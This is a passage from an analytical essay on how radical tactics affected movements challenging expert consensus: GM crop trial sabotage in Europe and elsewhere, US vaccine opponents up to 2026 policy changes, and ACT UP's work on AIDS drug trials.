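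The destruction of field trials angered scientists. About 1,500 French researchers, including two Nobel laureates, signed a petition in 2003 asking the government to protect their trials. In 2004 the heads of four French research organisations condemned the destruction, arguing that field trials were needed to answer open questions about the technology (Times Higher Education, 2004). Kuntz, a plant scientist who strongly opposes the activists, also describes intimidation away from the fields, including a death threat to Roland Douce, who coordinated the French Academy's report.

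The sabotage made research expensive and risky, whether or not it persuaded anybody. The French seed company Limagrain warned in 2007 that it would stop GM research in France if the destruction continued, and later moved its trials out of Europe. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports 1,687 applications for field trials in the EU from 1991 to 2001, but only 868 from 2002 to 2018. It attributes the decline partly to vandalism and partly to stricter rules. Companies also had less reason to test crops that they didn't expect to sell in Europe.

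France's last GM field trial ended in 2013. No law forbids new ones, but nobody had applied to run one by the time *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* was published, and French researchers had moved trials to countries such as Britain and Argentina.

One French institute tried to avoid conflict by letting opponents of GM crops help supervise its trial of virus-resistant vines at Colmar. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the vines anyway, according to *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, an account of the experiment. An appeal court acquitted 54 of them in 2014 because it found that the government had made an obvious error in authorising the trial.

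### Why Europe stopped approving GM crops

In June 1999, France, Greece and several other governments formed a minority large enough to block new approvals of GM crops in the EU. The EU passed no ban, but it approved no new GM crops for about five years, which amounted to a de facto moratorium. Radicals had been destroying field trials before this, but the timing does not by itself show that they caused the moratorium.

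The order of events in France makes that doubtful. The first American shipments of GM soya reached Europe in 1996, shortly after Britain admitted that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow" disease. The newspaper *Libération* warned of "mad soya" on its front page. In February 1997 Prime Minister Alain Juppé refused to let farmers grow a GM maize that the government's scientific commission had approved, and the commission's chairman resigned. French activists destroyed their first field trial four months later, and that November a new government authorised GM maize after all.

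A lawsuit did more to stop the maize. In September 1998 France's highest administrative court suspended its authorisation after Greenpeace appealed, arguing that nobody had properly assessed the risk from an antibiotic-resistance gene in the plant. Most of the destruction in France came after the moratorium had begun. Activists in Britain had damaged dozens of trials by June 1999, but Kuntz does not list Britain among the blocking governments.

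Food scares and earlier scandals explain the timing better. French politicians also remembered that in the mid-1980s haemophiliacs had received blood products known to carry HIV, and that three former ministers had later stood trial. According to Kuntz, their successors became unwilling to accept even a hypothetical risk once it was in the news. Between 1996 and 1999 public opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

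Supermarkets then eliminated much of the market for GM crops. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large European retailers followed by the spring of 1999, after campaigns by Friends of the Earth and other groups. Retailers and shoppers gave up little, since the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. Retailers remained cautious after the moratorium ended. The EU has authorised more than 60 GM crops for import, but *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* finds almost no food labelled as GM in shops in most member states. Farmers feed much of the imported crop to animals.

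The radicals probably mattered more after 1999. The best evidence is France's suspension of MON810, a GM maize made by the American company Monsanto. Moderate environmental groups negotiated a promise of a ban with President Nicolas Sarkozy's government in 2007. When the government was slow to honour it, sixteen activists, including Bové, began a hunger strike in January 2008. Nine days later the government suspended the crop, partly because of pressure from the radicals. Doherty and Hayes credit the volunteers who destroyed trials with putting GM crops at the top of the farming and environmental agenda.

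The EU approved a few GM crops after the moratorium, but most applications to grow them stalled. Writing in *Science*, Fresco counted more than a dozen stalled applications. Either too few governments would support them or the European Commission would not put them to a vote. Since 2015, member states have been free to ban the cultivation of a GM crop without claiming that it is dangerous.

Some supporters of a pause in AI development treat the moratorium as a precedent, because fairly small protests helped defeat a rich industry before any disaster happened. They also recognise that opponents of GM crops had sympathetic parties in government, a series of food scares and retailers they could pressure. They consider AI companies harder to boycott, and think sabotage might alienate the movement's allies inside them.

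### Why the United States carried on

American regulators kept approving GM crops throughout the European moratorium, and GM varieties now make up more than 90% of the maize, soya and cotton grown in the United States. The United States had radicals too. On New Year's Eve 1999, members of the Earth Liberation Front, an underground environmental group, set fire to a building at Michigan State University because of GM research there, causing about $1 million of damage. The arson was more extreme than cutting down a field of oilseed rape, but it was not followed by an American moratorium.

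Hiatt and Park (2013) offer one reason in *Lords of the Harvest*, a study of how the US Department of Agriculture decided whether to approve GM organisms. An agency accused of favouring an industry can defend itself by citing the assessments of other groups. Hiatt and Park found that assessments by other government agencies and by powerful outside groups, such as farmers' associations, affected approvals, and that their influence changed with the kind of threat the department faced.

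Farmers' associations can say that their members want the seed, but they have no special knowledge of toxicology, so the department was using their political support to protect a technical decision. Farmers may also favour the crops that work best, which regulators might have approved anyway.

The French government had no such protection. Kuntz reports that France's main farmers' union, though usually open to new technology, did not support GM crops in the 1990s because it was trying to restore public trust after the mad cow crisis. This may explain much of the difference between the two countries, since protesters made similar accusations in both but only American regulators could point to large numbers of farmers who disagreed.

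### Two wheat trials

In July 2011 Greenpeace activists in protective suits entered a research station near Canberra and cut down a trial of GM wheat with garden trimmers. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had altered the starch in its wheat to try to make bread healthier. Greenpeace objected to plans to feed the wheat to human volunteers and criticised the agency's links with industry. Two activists pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences, and Greenpeace paid CSIRO A$280,000. Australia continued to license GM trials and grow GM cotton and canola. A contrast effect was unlikely because the same organisation destroyed the wheat, wrote reports and lobbied ministers.

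In England, scientists appealed to the public before the activists arrived. Researchers at Rothamsted, a publicly funded institute north of London, had designed wheat that gave off an odour aphids release when in danger. In the laboratory, it repelled aphids and attracted the wasps that attack them. A group called Take the Flour Back announced that it would pull up the wheat on 27 May 2012 to "decontaminate" the field. GM Freeze, a coalition of moderate groups, had already objected to the trial through official channels.

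The scientists replied with an open letter and a video asking the activists to talk to them instead. They pointed out that opponents complained of too little testing and were about to destroy a test. More than 6,000 people signed a petition supporting the scientists. An intruder did minor damage a week before the protest. On the day, police kept a few hundred demonstrators away from the field, and the trial went ahead. Fences and guards cost more than the research. A Rothamsted scientist who had seen activists wreck trials there in the late 1990s recalls in *How to eat an idea* how disturbing the threat was.

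The threat drew experts into the public debate, where they made their case well, which harms a movement that opposes expert consensus. The results, published in 2015, helped the trial's opponents because the wheat failed to repel aphids in the field.

Activists had also damaged almost a fifth of Britain's farm-scale trials, yet the surviving fields showed in 2003 that growing GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife than growing the conventional crops. If the activists had destroyed every trial, they would have lost some of their best evidence. The government was prepared to license only a GM maize, which its maker, Bayer, withdrew in 2004. Bayer blamed the conditions the government had attached, though Doherty and Hayes also count more than 50 protests against the company in the preceding months.

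Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who had helped destroy British field trials in the 1990s, publicly apologised for it in January 2013 and said that reading the science had changed his mind.

### Golden Rice and the Nobel laureates

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers meant it for poor countries where a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children. They planned to let poor farmers save and replant the seed without paying royalties, which weakened the usual objections about corporate control. Opponents answered that the rice would win acceptance for other GM crops, and that people needed a more varied diet.

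In August 2013 a crowd of up to 400 people broke into a government research station in the Bicol region of the Philippines and uprooted a Golden Rice trial. Local farmers' organisations claimed responsibility, but supporters of the rice said most of the crowd were political activists. The Stop Golden Rice Network, an alliance that includes the Filipino farmers' and scientists' group MASIPAG, has since celebrated the anniversary. Eleven prominent scientists condemned the attack in an editorial in *Science*.

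The attack destroyed only one of several trial sites. A bigger delay arose because the plant produced less grain than local varieties and needed more breeding. The Philippines approved it as food in 2019 and in 2021 became the first country to approve it for farming.

In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter calling on Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, particularly Golden Rice. They asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking the rice, which was still not ready after two decades of work. Most of the laureates had won their prizes for research unrelated to farming, so the letter relied more on scientific prestige than on specialist knowledge. It shows how far Greenpeace's standing had fallen among eminent scientists, but Greenpeace continued its campaign.

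The movement also kept its influence in court. In December 2015, the Philippine Supreme Court stopped field trials of an insect-resistant GM aubergine after a petition by Greenpeace and others. It reversed itself in July 2016 because the trials were already over. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both the aubergine and Golden Rice after a petition by MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others. The judges cited conflicting scientific opinions and the lack of full certainty, so the opponents did not have to prove that the rice was harmful.

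### Europe loosens its rules

European opponents won a similar victory in 2018. Nine French organisations had brought a case about plants whose genes breeders alter without adding any from another species. According to *The history of GM crops in Italy*, the case led the EU's highest court to rule that gene-edited plants are subject to the same rules as older GM crops. One of the nine was the Confédération Paysanne, a union that won even though its members had destroyed French trials for years.

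Legislators have now undone part of that ruling. A law announced on 17 June 2026 in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will count as conventional crops, while those with larger changes will remain under the old GM rules and need a risk assessment. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide cannot enter the first category, however small the change. The law will apply two years after it comes into force. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) complained that the law failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

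The law is the movement's largest defeat in Europe, but sabotage probably did not cause it. The law came almost thirty years after the first attacks, when the public had grown less worried about GM food and governments wanted crops that could survive drought. Opponents also kept the old rules in place for the kinds of crop they had fought hardest.

Radical acts therefore seem to have hurt the movement mainly among scientists, most of whom already disagreed with it. Its influence depended more on judges, retailers and ministers, few of whom held the destroyed trials against it. The public did not clearly side with the scientists. In a 2011 French poll reported by Rice Today, people still believed that science improved their lives, but 58% no longer believed experts on GM crops. The blood scandal and the food scares could account for much of that distrust. Whatever its cause, it did more harm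 to the scientists whose trials had been destroyed than to the activists.

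## Vaccines and the opponents of medical consensus

In February 2025 the US Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., for years one of the country's best-known critics of vaccines, as head of the Department of Health and Human Services. Less than six years earlier, activists on his side of the issue had blocked the doors of California's legislature, and one of them had thrown red liquid on state senators. Such tactics did not keep the movement out of power, whatever they did to its reputation. It is harder to say whether they helped, because the pandemic and party politics changed so much in between.

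Doctors' organisations overwhelmingly recommend childhood vaccines. Repeated studies have contradicted the most famous claim against them, that the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism. A 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no more autism among those who had received the vaccine than among those who had not.

### Who is radical and who is moderate

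Some opponents think vaccines do more harm than good and want people to refuse them. Others object only to mandates, such as laws that keep unvaccinated children out of school.

Organisations are hard to sort this way because more people dislike mandates than vaccines, which gives groups that reject vaccines good reason to talk about mandates. The Fairmont Sentinel's *Vaccine opponents 'rebrand' message* (2020) describes research on more than 200 Facebook pages that supported vaccine refusal. It also describes protesters who campaigned for "medical freedom" against a flu vaccine mandate in Massachusetts. The epidemiologist René Najera told Michigan Public (2020) that activists had also borrowed the slogan "My body, my choice" from supporters of abortion rights.

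Tactics are easier to observe. Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy used to chair, makes claims that most doctors consider extreme, but it mainly publishes, lobbies and sues. The Freedom Angels, a Californian group formed in 2019, talked mostly about parents' freedom to choose and held street protests. Children's Health Defense is therefore the more moderate of the two in its tactics.

### California's exemption law

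California stopped accepting personal beliefs as a reason to skip school vaccinations after a measles outbreak at Disneyland. Medical exemptions then more than quadrupled in three years, to 0.9% of kindergartners, and some doctors were suspected of selling them. Senate Bill 276, written by the paediatrician and state senator Richard Pan, allowed the state health department to review exemptions at schools where fewer than 95% of students were vaccinated, and those from doctors who wrote five or more in a year, according to the Portland Press Herald.

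Pan had first wanted every exemption to require state approval. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for a narrower bill and promised in June 2019 to sign it. The Senate passed it on 4 September by 28 votes to 11. KFF Health News' *California Lawmakers Send Contested Vaccine Bill To Governor. Will He Sign It?* (2019) reports that every Republican voted against it and every Democrat voted for it, except one who did not vote. But by then Newsom had surprised Pan by making new demands on Twitter. According to Respectful Insolence (2019), a blog hostile to the anti-vaccine movement, one demand was to drop a rule that doctors swear under penalty of perjury that they were not granting exemptions for money.

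CBS News' *Anti-Vaccination Protesters Demonstrate At Capitol In Sacramento; Governor Signs Vaccination Exemption Bill* reports that on 9 September protesters blocked entrances to the Capitol, filled its hallways and resisted the police, who arrested several of them. They delayed both chambers, but legislators passed Newsom's changes anyway and he signed the legislation within an hour. Four days later a woman threw red liquid from the Senate gallery and said something about "dead babies", according to the Associated Press' *California Senate disrupted by liquid thrown from gallery*. Her act came too late to affect the legislation.

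The opponents lost, although the law was weaker than Pan's first draft. Protest may have made Newsom hesitate, which would be a positive flank effect if moderate lobbyists then got some of what they wanted. But Newsom set his first conditions three months before the arrests, and he was also under pressure from people using accepted means. Kennedy himself had come to Sacramento that June to lobby against the bill with the actress Jessica Biel. The vote also followed party lines, so there were few legislators anyone could have won over or put off.

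Some moderates worried about guilt by association. Melissa Floyd of Immunity Education, which opposed the mandate bills, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *California vaccine bill protester throws red liquid on lawmakers* (2019) that the "respectable majority" always had to answer for people who broke the law. Her complaint shows that she feared the association would hurt her group, but not that it did. A fall in donations to groups like hers, or legislators who stopped meeting them, would be better evidence. Pan told Michigan Public that the protesters were instead raising money from their activities, but he was their main target and gave no figures.

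The law itself seems to have worked. About 96% of California's kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine in the 2024–25 school year, well above the national rate.

### Protest during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign

In the spring of 2020, many opponents of SB 276 joined protests against stay-at-home orders. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist, told KFF Health News that they were exploiting anti-government feeling to stay relevant and that the strategy might work. By December, Devin Burghart, who tracks the far right, thought the movement had adopted the language of militias. It had begun as "essentially wine moms and health-conscious yoga types", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-vaccine and alt-right groups team up to stoke fears of COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). Hotez and Burghart both oppose these groups, but they describe a movement that was gaining allies while becoming more extreme.

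The best-known disruption of the vaccination campaign came on 30 January 2021 at Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles. About 50 picketers with bullhorns told people waiting for a vaccine that they were lab rats, according to Sapiens' *What Does the American Dream Have to do With the COVID-19 Vaccine?*. Officials closed the entrance for about an hour but said everyone with an appointment still got a dose. Protesters had more effect in north Georgia that summer, where the state's health commissioner said staff shut down a vaccination event because of harassment.

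Harassment probably did more damage by driving people out of public health. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University surveyed local health departments and found 1,499 reports of harassment between March 2020 and January 2021, in 57% of the departments that replied. Over the same period, 222 public health officials left their posts nationally, more than a third of them after harassment. Most of this happened before vaccines were widely available, when people were angry about masks and closures. Exhaustion must also have contributed to the departures.

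These people worked for the other side, so they were not experts abandoning a cause because of its radicals. A movement that opposes expert consensus can gain from this even if the public strongly disapproves of its behaviour.

The vaccination programme still gave about 81% of Americans at least one dose by May 2023. The largest gap in uptake was political, and a few dozen picketers at a stadium can't explain its size. By the autumn of 2021, roughly 90% of Democratic adults but only 60% of Republicans reported having had a dose.

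The movement did much better against mandates. As clinics gave out the first doses, state legislators were already introducing bills to protect people who refused them. Vice counted 16 Ohio House Republicans backing a ban on what they called discrimination against the unvaccinated. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. California announced a COVID-19 vaccine mandate for schoolchildren in 2021 and abandoned it in 2023 without enforcing it. By March 2025, the last 15 American colleges that required the vaccine had dropped the rule, according to KFF's *HHS Public Health Policy Actions Under the Trump Administration 2025-2026*.

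These results suited moderates who opposed only mandates, but factors other than the protests help explain them. By then, most people had caught the virus or been vaccinated, and vaccinated people could clearly still spread it, which weakened the case for mandates. The Supreme Court ruled on how much power Congress had given the agency, which did not depend on how protesters behaved.

### What happened to trust and vaccination rates

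The kindergartner figures below come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that issues vaccine advice. The other figures come from national surveys.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with "a lot" of trust in doctors and hospitals | 71.5% (April 2020) | 40.1% (January 2024) |
| Adults with at least a fair amount of trust in the CDC on vaccines | 63% (September 2023) | about half (January 2026) |
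| Adults who think the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweigh its risks | 88% (2019) | 88% (2023) |
| Adults who think schools should require the MMR vaccine | 82% (2019) | 70% (2023) |
| Kindergartners with the MMR vaccine | 95.2% (2019–20) | 92.5% (2024–25) |
| Kindergartners with an exemption from a required vaccine | about 2.5% (2019–20) | 3.6% (2024–25) |

The public lost a lot of confidence in doctors and became somewhat less supportive of mandates, but its opinion of the MMR vaccine did not change between 2019 and 2023. One would expect this if arguments about freedom had persuaded more people than arguments about danger. Support for school requirements fell from 79% to 57% among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats. A general reaction to the protesters does not explain this difference well, since members of both parties could see the protests on the news. Protest may still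 have helped make vaccination a partisan issue by bringing vaccine opponents together with groups on the right.

The pandemic had effects of its own. April 2020 was an unusual starting point because people were applauding hospital staff and trust was probably higher than normal. Children missed check-ups, and some never caught up. Officials also made mistakes. They advised the public against masks and then reversed themselves, and in March 2021 the CDC's director said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", which outbreaks that summer disproved. All of this happened within about two years, so national surveys can't show how much each event contributed. Comparing otherwise similar counties with and without disruptive protests would be more informative.

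The later fall in trust in the CDC has another cause, since much of it came from Democrats who had trusted the agency until Kennedy took charge.

### How critics of vaccine policy gained office

Kennedy ran for president in 2024, then withdrew and endorsed Donald Trump. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which drew on almost 100 interviews, reports that the two agreed on Make America Healthy Again, an initiative against chronic disease and poor nutrition. The initiative's food proposals were more popular than Kennedy's views on vaccines.

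Kennedy's record nearly kept him from the job. *RFK Jr.'s Broken Promises at HHS* (Seitz and Norman, 2026) describes the guarantees about vaccines that he gave worried senators before the Senate confirmed him by 52 votes to 48. These senators were bargaining with him over his own views and plans, and his alliance with Trump is enough to explain why most Republicans voted for him, even if the protesters made him seem reasonable by contrast.

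The main changes since then were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy announces that the CDC will stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women |
| June 2025 | Kennedy dismisses all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) and begins to replace them |
| August 2025 | The administration fires the CDC's director, Susan Monarez |
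| January 2026 | The CDC's acting director approves a childhood schedule with fewer vaccines for every child |
| March 2026 | A federal judge suspends the schedule and 13 of Kennedy's appointments |
| August 2026 | President Trump orders the government to pursue much the same changes by another route |

ACIP is the committee of outside experts whose advice the CDC had normally followed. Many federal and state laws refer to that advice, for example to determine which vaccines insurers must cover. The replacement members Kennedy chose included several vaccine sceptics, CTV News reports. According to a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, Monarez lost her job after refusing to approve vaccine recommendations in advance. In December 2025 the new committee heard from Aaron Siri, a lawyer known for suing over vaccines, as it discussed the childhood vaccine schedule.

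Federal officials then wrote the January schedule without following the usual process, even with the new committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), the schedule removed no vaccine entirely, but it no longer recommended some, including those against flu and rotavirus, for all children. Parents were to discuss these vaccines with a doctor or, in some cases, have their child vaccinated only if the child was at high risk.

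The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March Judge Brian Murphy restored the May 2025 vaccine schedule. He saw the bypassing of ACIP as a sign of "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise" that the committee embodied (quoted by the Groom Law Group). Reuters' *COVID Shots, Newer Vaccines in Limbo After Court Dinged Kennedy's Advisory Panel* (2026) reports that he also found most of the committee's new members unqualified, and that decisions on new COVID-19 and flu vaccines stalled. Children's Health Defense had filed a brief supporting the government.

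The government appealed over the appointments. Its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". According to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, the appeal judges seemed doubtful about the order at a hearing in early October, and one of them could not tell what authority Murphy had relied on. They had not ruled by 23 October. A government victory would bring back Kennedy's committee but not the January schedule, which the appeal doesn't cover.

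Trump's order of 10 August would cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11 and let a task force of federal officials adjust the schedule, according to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). The order also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, which no company is licensed to sell in the United States. The administration says it is following countries such as Denmark, but Denmark uses the combined vaccine, and most European countries recommend vaccines against 15 or more diseases.

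### Replacing the experts

Scientific panels should be the hardest audience for a movement like this one to persuade, but Kennedy could dismiss ACIP's members instead of persuading them. Some expert authority belongs to an office, and a politician can give that office to someone else. The credibility hypothesis does not account for this, because it treats expert authority as something the public grants and may withdraw.

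The new officials did not inherit their predecessors' reputation. KFF counts 30 states, including Washington, DC, that have moved away from federal advice on at least one childhood vaccine. Private insurers have promised to keep their existing coverage through 2027. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for information, and that some write their own. In a KFF poll in January 2026, adults who had heard about the new schedule were twice as likely to expect it to harm children's health as to improve it.

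Yet the opponents can benefit even if few people believe them. Parents now hear the CDC disagree with their own paediatrician, much as voters once heard doctors disagree about fluoride, and some will put off a vaccine until the matter seems settled. Supporters of vaccination also have to tell people to trust experts while warning them against the country's main public health agency.

HHS used distrust as an argument for the January schedule. Its assessment cited a study showing a decline in trust in health care, linked that decline to separate data on falling vaccination rates, and suggested that leaving more decisions to parents and doctors might restore confidence. The two declines could have a common cause, such as the pandemic, and the remedy is unproven. But the argument lets a movement that has spread doubt about vaccines use that doubt to change policy without first winning the scientific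 dispute.

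## AIDS activists who learned the science

In the late 1980s, AIDS activists won concessions from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), partly by learning enough science to argue with the agencies' experts. They also occupied offices and disrupted a scientific conference, and one of their leaders called health officials "equal to Hitler". Few people can judge the design of a drug trial, so the credibility hypothesis predicts that these tactics would seriously hurt their cause.

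The main group was the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which the playwright Larry Kramer and others started in New York in early 1987. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) is the fullest account of its dealings with researchers, written by a sociologist who interviewed people on both sides and admits strong sympathy for the activists.

ACT UP mostly accepted that HIV causes AIDS and that controlled trials can show which drugs work, but it attacked the rules for running those trials. It therefore differed from climate groups, which invoke an expert consensus, and from vaccine critics, who oppose one. Its demonstrators were the movement's radical flank. The moderates included Project Inform, a San Francisco group that advised patients about treatments, and ACT UP's own Treatment and Data Committee, whose members joined the protests and then negotiated with the officials they had denounced.

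### The dispute over drug trials

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or something else, often an inactive pill called a placebo. In the first such trial of the HIV drug AZT, 145 patients got AZT and 137 got a placebo. By September 1986, 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died, and the researchers stopped the trial early. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987.

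Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired a foundation for AIDS research, called the placebo trial of AZT "an insult to morality". To show that AZT worked, researchers needed enough people on the placebo to die or fall seriously ill. Douglas Richman, one of the AZT researchers, replied that doctors had believed in three earlier treatments for viral infections until placebo trials showed that each did more harm than good. AZT had no effect on patients' infections for the first six weeks, so doctors without a comparison group might have rejected it as merely toxic. Krim suggested comparing treated patients with the records of earlier ones, but care for people with AIDS was improving so fast that an FDA official doubted whether the comparison would be fair.

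Patients could also spoil a trial. Some in Miami opened their capsules and tasted the contents, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. Others pooled their pills so that everyone got some of the drug. In a hypothetical trial, a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10%. If a third of the placebo group secretly take the drug, that group's death rate falls to about 17% (⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 10%). The difference between the groups shrinks from ten points to under seven, and researchers need about twice as many patients to detect it. Blood tests in a later AZT trial revealed very little sharing, but the activists could reasonably argue that trials were less reliable when patients hated them.

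Researchers kept many people out of trials to get "clean" data. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from an infection but could not join a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried another. One New York site screened 150 people for a trial of a newer HIV drug, ddI, and found three who qualified. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought many of these exclusions unnecessary. Random assignment should spread patients taking other medicines fairly evenly between the groups, and doctors will eventually prescribe the drug to such patients anyway.

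A third dispute was over what counted as evidence of benefit. The FDA wanted to see fewer deaths or serious infections, which could take years. Activists wanted it to accept a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure that stands in for the real outcome. The obvious candidate was the number of T cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, explained that although patients with more T cells live longer, a drug that raises the number of T cells will not necessarily lengthen their lives. Certain heart drugs, for example, had improved the accepted marker for heart disease but tripled the risk of sudden death.

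Patients wanted drugs before the FDA had approved them. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral drug division, argued that nobody would join a trial of a drug they could get elsewhere, so wide access would slow the research that helped everyone. Martin Delaney of Project Inform argued that wide access would help the trials. Desperate people were lying to get into them and dropping out when they suspected they were on the placebo. If they could get the drug some other way, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

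### From the street to the committee room

On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand people surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, some lying down with mock tombstones that read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about 200. ACT UP had prepared a 35-page handbook on how the FDA approved drugs, and its media committee condensed it into a few demands for the press. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP's New York chapter, said the protest "was theater and we knew it was theater." He recalled that a meeting with the agency two weeks later went very differently from earlier ones. The activists had shown that they could draw a large crowd, and they arrived with a short list of issues they understood.

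Most members of the Treatment and Data Committee started as novices. Iris Long, who taught new recruits, was a pharmaceutical chemist, but Mark Harrington was a scriptwriter. He stayed up one night listing every word he didn't know, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, read a foot-high stack of papers about one drug some ten times before it made sense. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) quotes Richman saying that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was so inaccurate that Richman would have punished a medical student for it. In Richman's view, Harrington later became "a very sophisticated important contributor".

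Epstein calls this mixture of borrowed science and patients' own experience "lay expertise." Knowing the vocabulary got activists a hearing, because researchers felt obliged to answer a sound argument whoever made it. Activists also spoke for the people researchers needed as volunteers. They combined moral and scientific arguments, for instance that including more women and minorities would be fairer and would show how drugs worked in everyone who might take them. They also took sides in existing disputes among experts, such as Byar's quarrel with researchers over entry rules.

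The activists' knowledge of the science changed how experts reacted to their protests. At a government hearing in early 1989, about fifty activists dangled their watches to show that time was running out. Louis Lasagna, an authority on clinical trials, chaired the committee. He thought the activists looked almost proud of being bizarre, but he also said that they "must have read everything I ever wrote".

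That June, activists disrupted the opening of the international AIDS conference in Montreal and handed out their own plan for AIDS research. Ellenberg was nervous about approaching a group of men in muscle shirts and earrings to get a copy. She wrote many objections in the margins but found other points sensible. She shared the plan with fellow statisticians and later invited activists to their meetings. The activists also changed their minds there. Jim Eigo, who had seen no need for placebos, came to accept them when a short trial could settle an important question.

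Running trials well was even more persuasive. In 1987 Michael Callen, an activist with AIDS, asked Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible for AIDS trials, to recommend the drug pentamidine for preventing a deadly form of pneumonia. Fauci refused because there was no good evidence that it worked. Callen's organisation in New York and a group of San Francisco doctors then tested the drug themselves. FDA staff inspected the New York group's methods and paperwork, and the agency approved inhaled pentamidine in 1989. It was the first time the FDA had approved a drug using only data from trials run by community doctors and patients.

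ACT UP next wanted seats on the committees that chose which drugs the NIH would test. On 21 May 1990 about a thousand people protested at the NIH campus and occupied the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the trials programme. Police arrested 82 of them. John James, who edited a newsletter on AIDS treatments, pointed out that the public could picture the FDA withholding drugs but could not easily judge complaints about research priorities, which made this a harder subject for a protest. Some activists had arranged to have dinner with Fauci before the protest to tell him about it and assure him that they still wanted to talk.

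Fauci opened the committees' meetings later that year and gave seats to 22 representatives of groups affected by AIDS. In return, he wanted activists to tone down their rhetoric. The main changes in these years were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 1988 | The FDA lets patients import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use |
| June 1989 | Fauci backs a "parallel track", which gives promising drugs to patients who can't join a trial |
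| 1990 | Patients' representatives join the NIH trial committees |
| October 1990 | Leading statisticians and an AIDS researcher call for broader entry rules in the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| 1991 | The FDA approves ddI, relying heavily on T-cell counts |
| April 1992 | The FDA creates accelerated approval, which allows sales based on a surrogate marker if the company does further studies |

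### The cathedral protest and the split

In ACT UP's most notorious protest, on 10 December 1989, several thousand people demonstrated at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York against Cardinal John O'Connor, who opposed abortion and teaching about condoms. Some activists interrupted Mass, and one crumbled a communion wafer. Politicians and other gay organisations condemned the interruption, and some ACT UP members thought it a mistake because the wafer got more attention than the cardinal's policies. The protest was not about trial design, and the activists' knowledge of statistics did not help them answer a charge of sacrilege. Yet ACT UP gained its committee seats within about a year, so the anger does not seem to have spread to the officials who ran the trials.

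Working inside the NIH divided the movement more. Members of ACT UP's Women's Caucus had to hold a sit-in to get a meeting with officials whom the men on the Treatment and Data Committee met routinely. They were furious to find committee members on their way to a social event with those officials, and some proposed that nobody in ACT UP meet government officials for six months. Harrington could not understand why people would refuse access they had demanded for years. In 1992 the committee's core members left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a smaller organisation that chose its own members.

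Critics thought the insiders had joined the other side. Jason Heyman, a San Francisco activist who wanted to discuss alternative treatments, said they had become "a wall" between other activists and the establishment. Garance Franke-Ruta, a former ACT UP member who joined TAG, had a subtler concern, that activists asked for less as they learned what was scientifically possible.

But activists outside could also be wrong about the science. Members of the Women's Caucus attacked a planned trial of AZT in pregnant women as unethical "bad science", partly because they thought it put the fetus before the mother. Several Black women who helped run the trial denounced the protesters. In 1994 the results showed that more than a quarter of babies whose mothers took the placebo had HIV, compared with 8% of those whose mothers took AZT. Questions remained about the drug's long-term effects on the children,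 but if the protesters had stopped the trial, doctors would have learned much later how to prevent many of these infections.

### Doubts about faster approval

The campaign for quicker approval soon looked less successful. In April 1993, researchers in Britain, Ireland and France reported preliminary results from Concorde, a trial that compared starting AZT before symptoms appeared with waiting. Patients who started early had more T cells, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 93% of those in the waiting group. About a third of the waiting group had begun taking AZT before falling ill, which may have hidden some benefit of starting early. Even so, the trial cast doubt on T-cell counts, the marker that activists had persuaded the FDA to accept.

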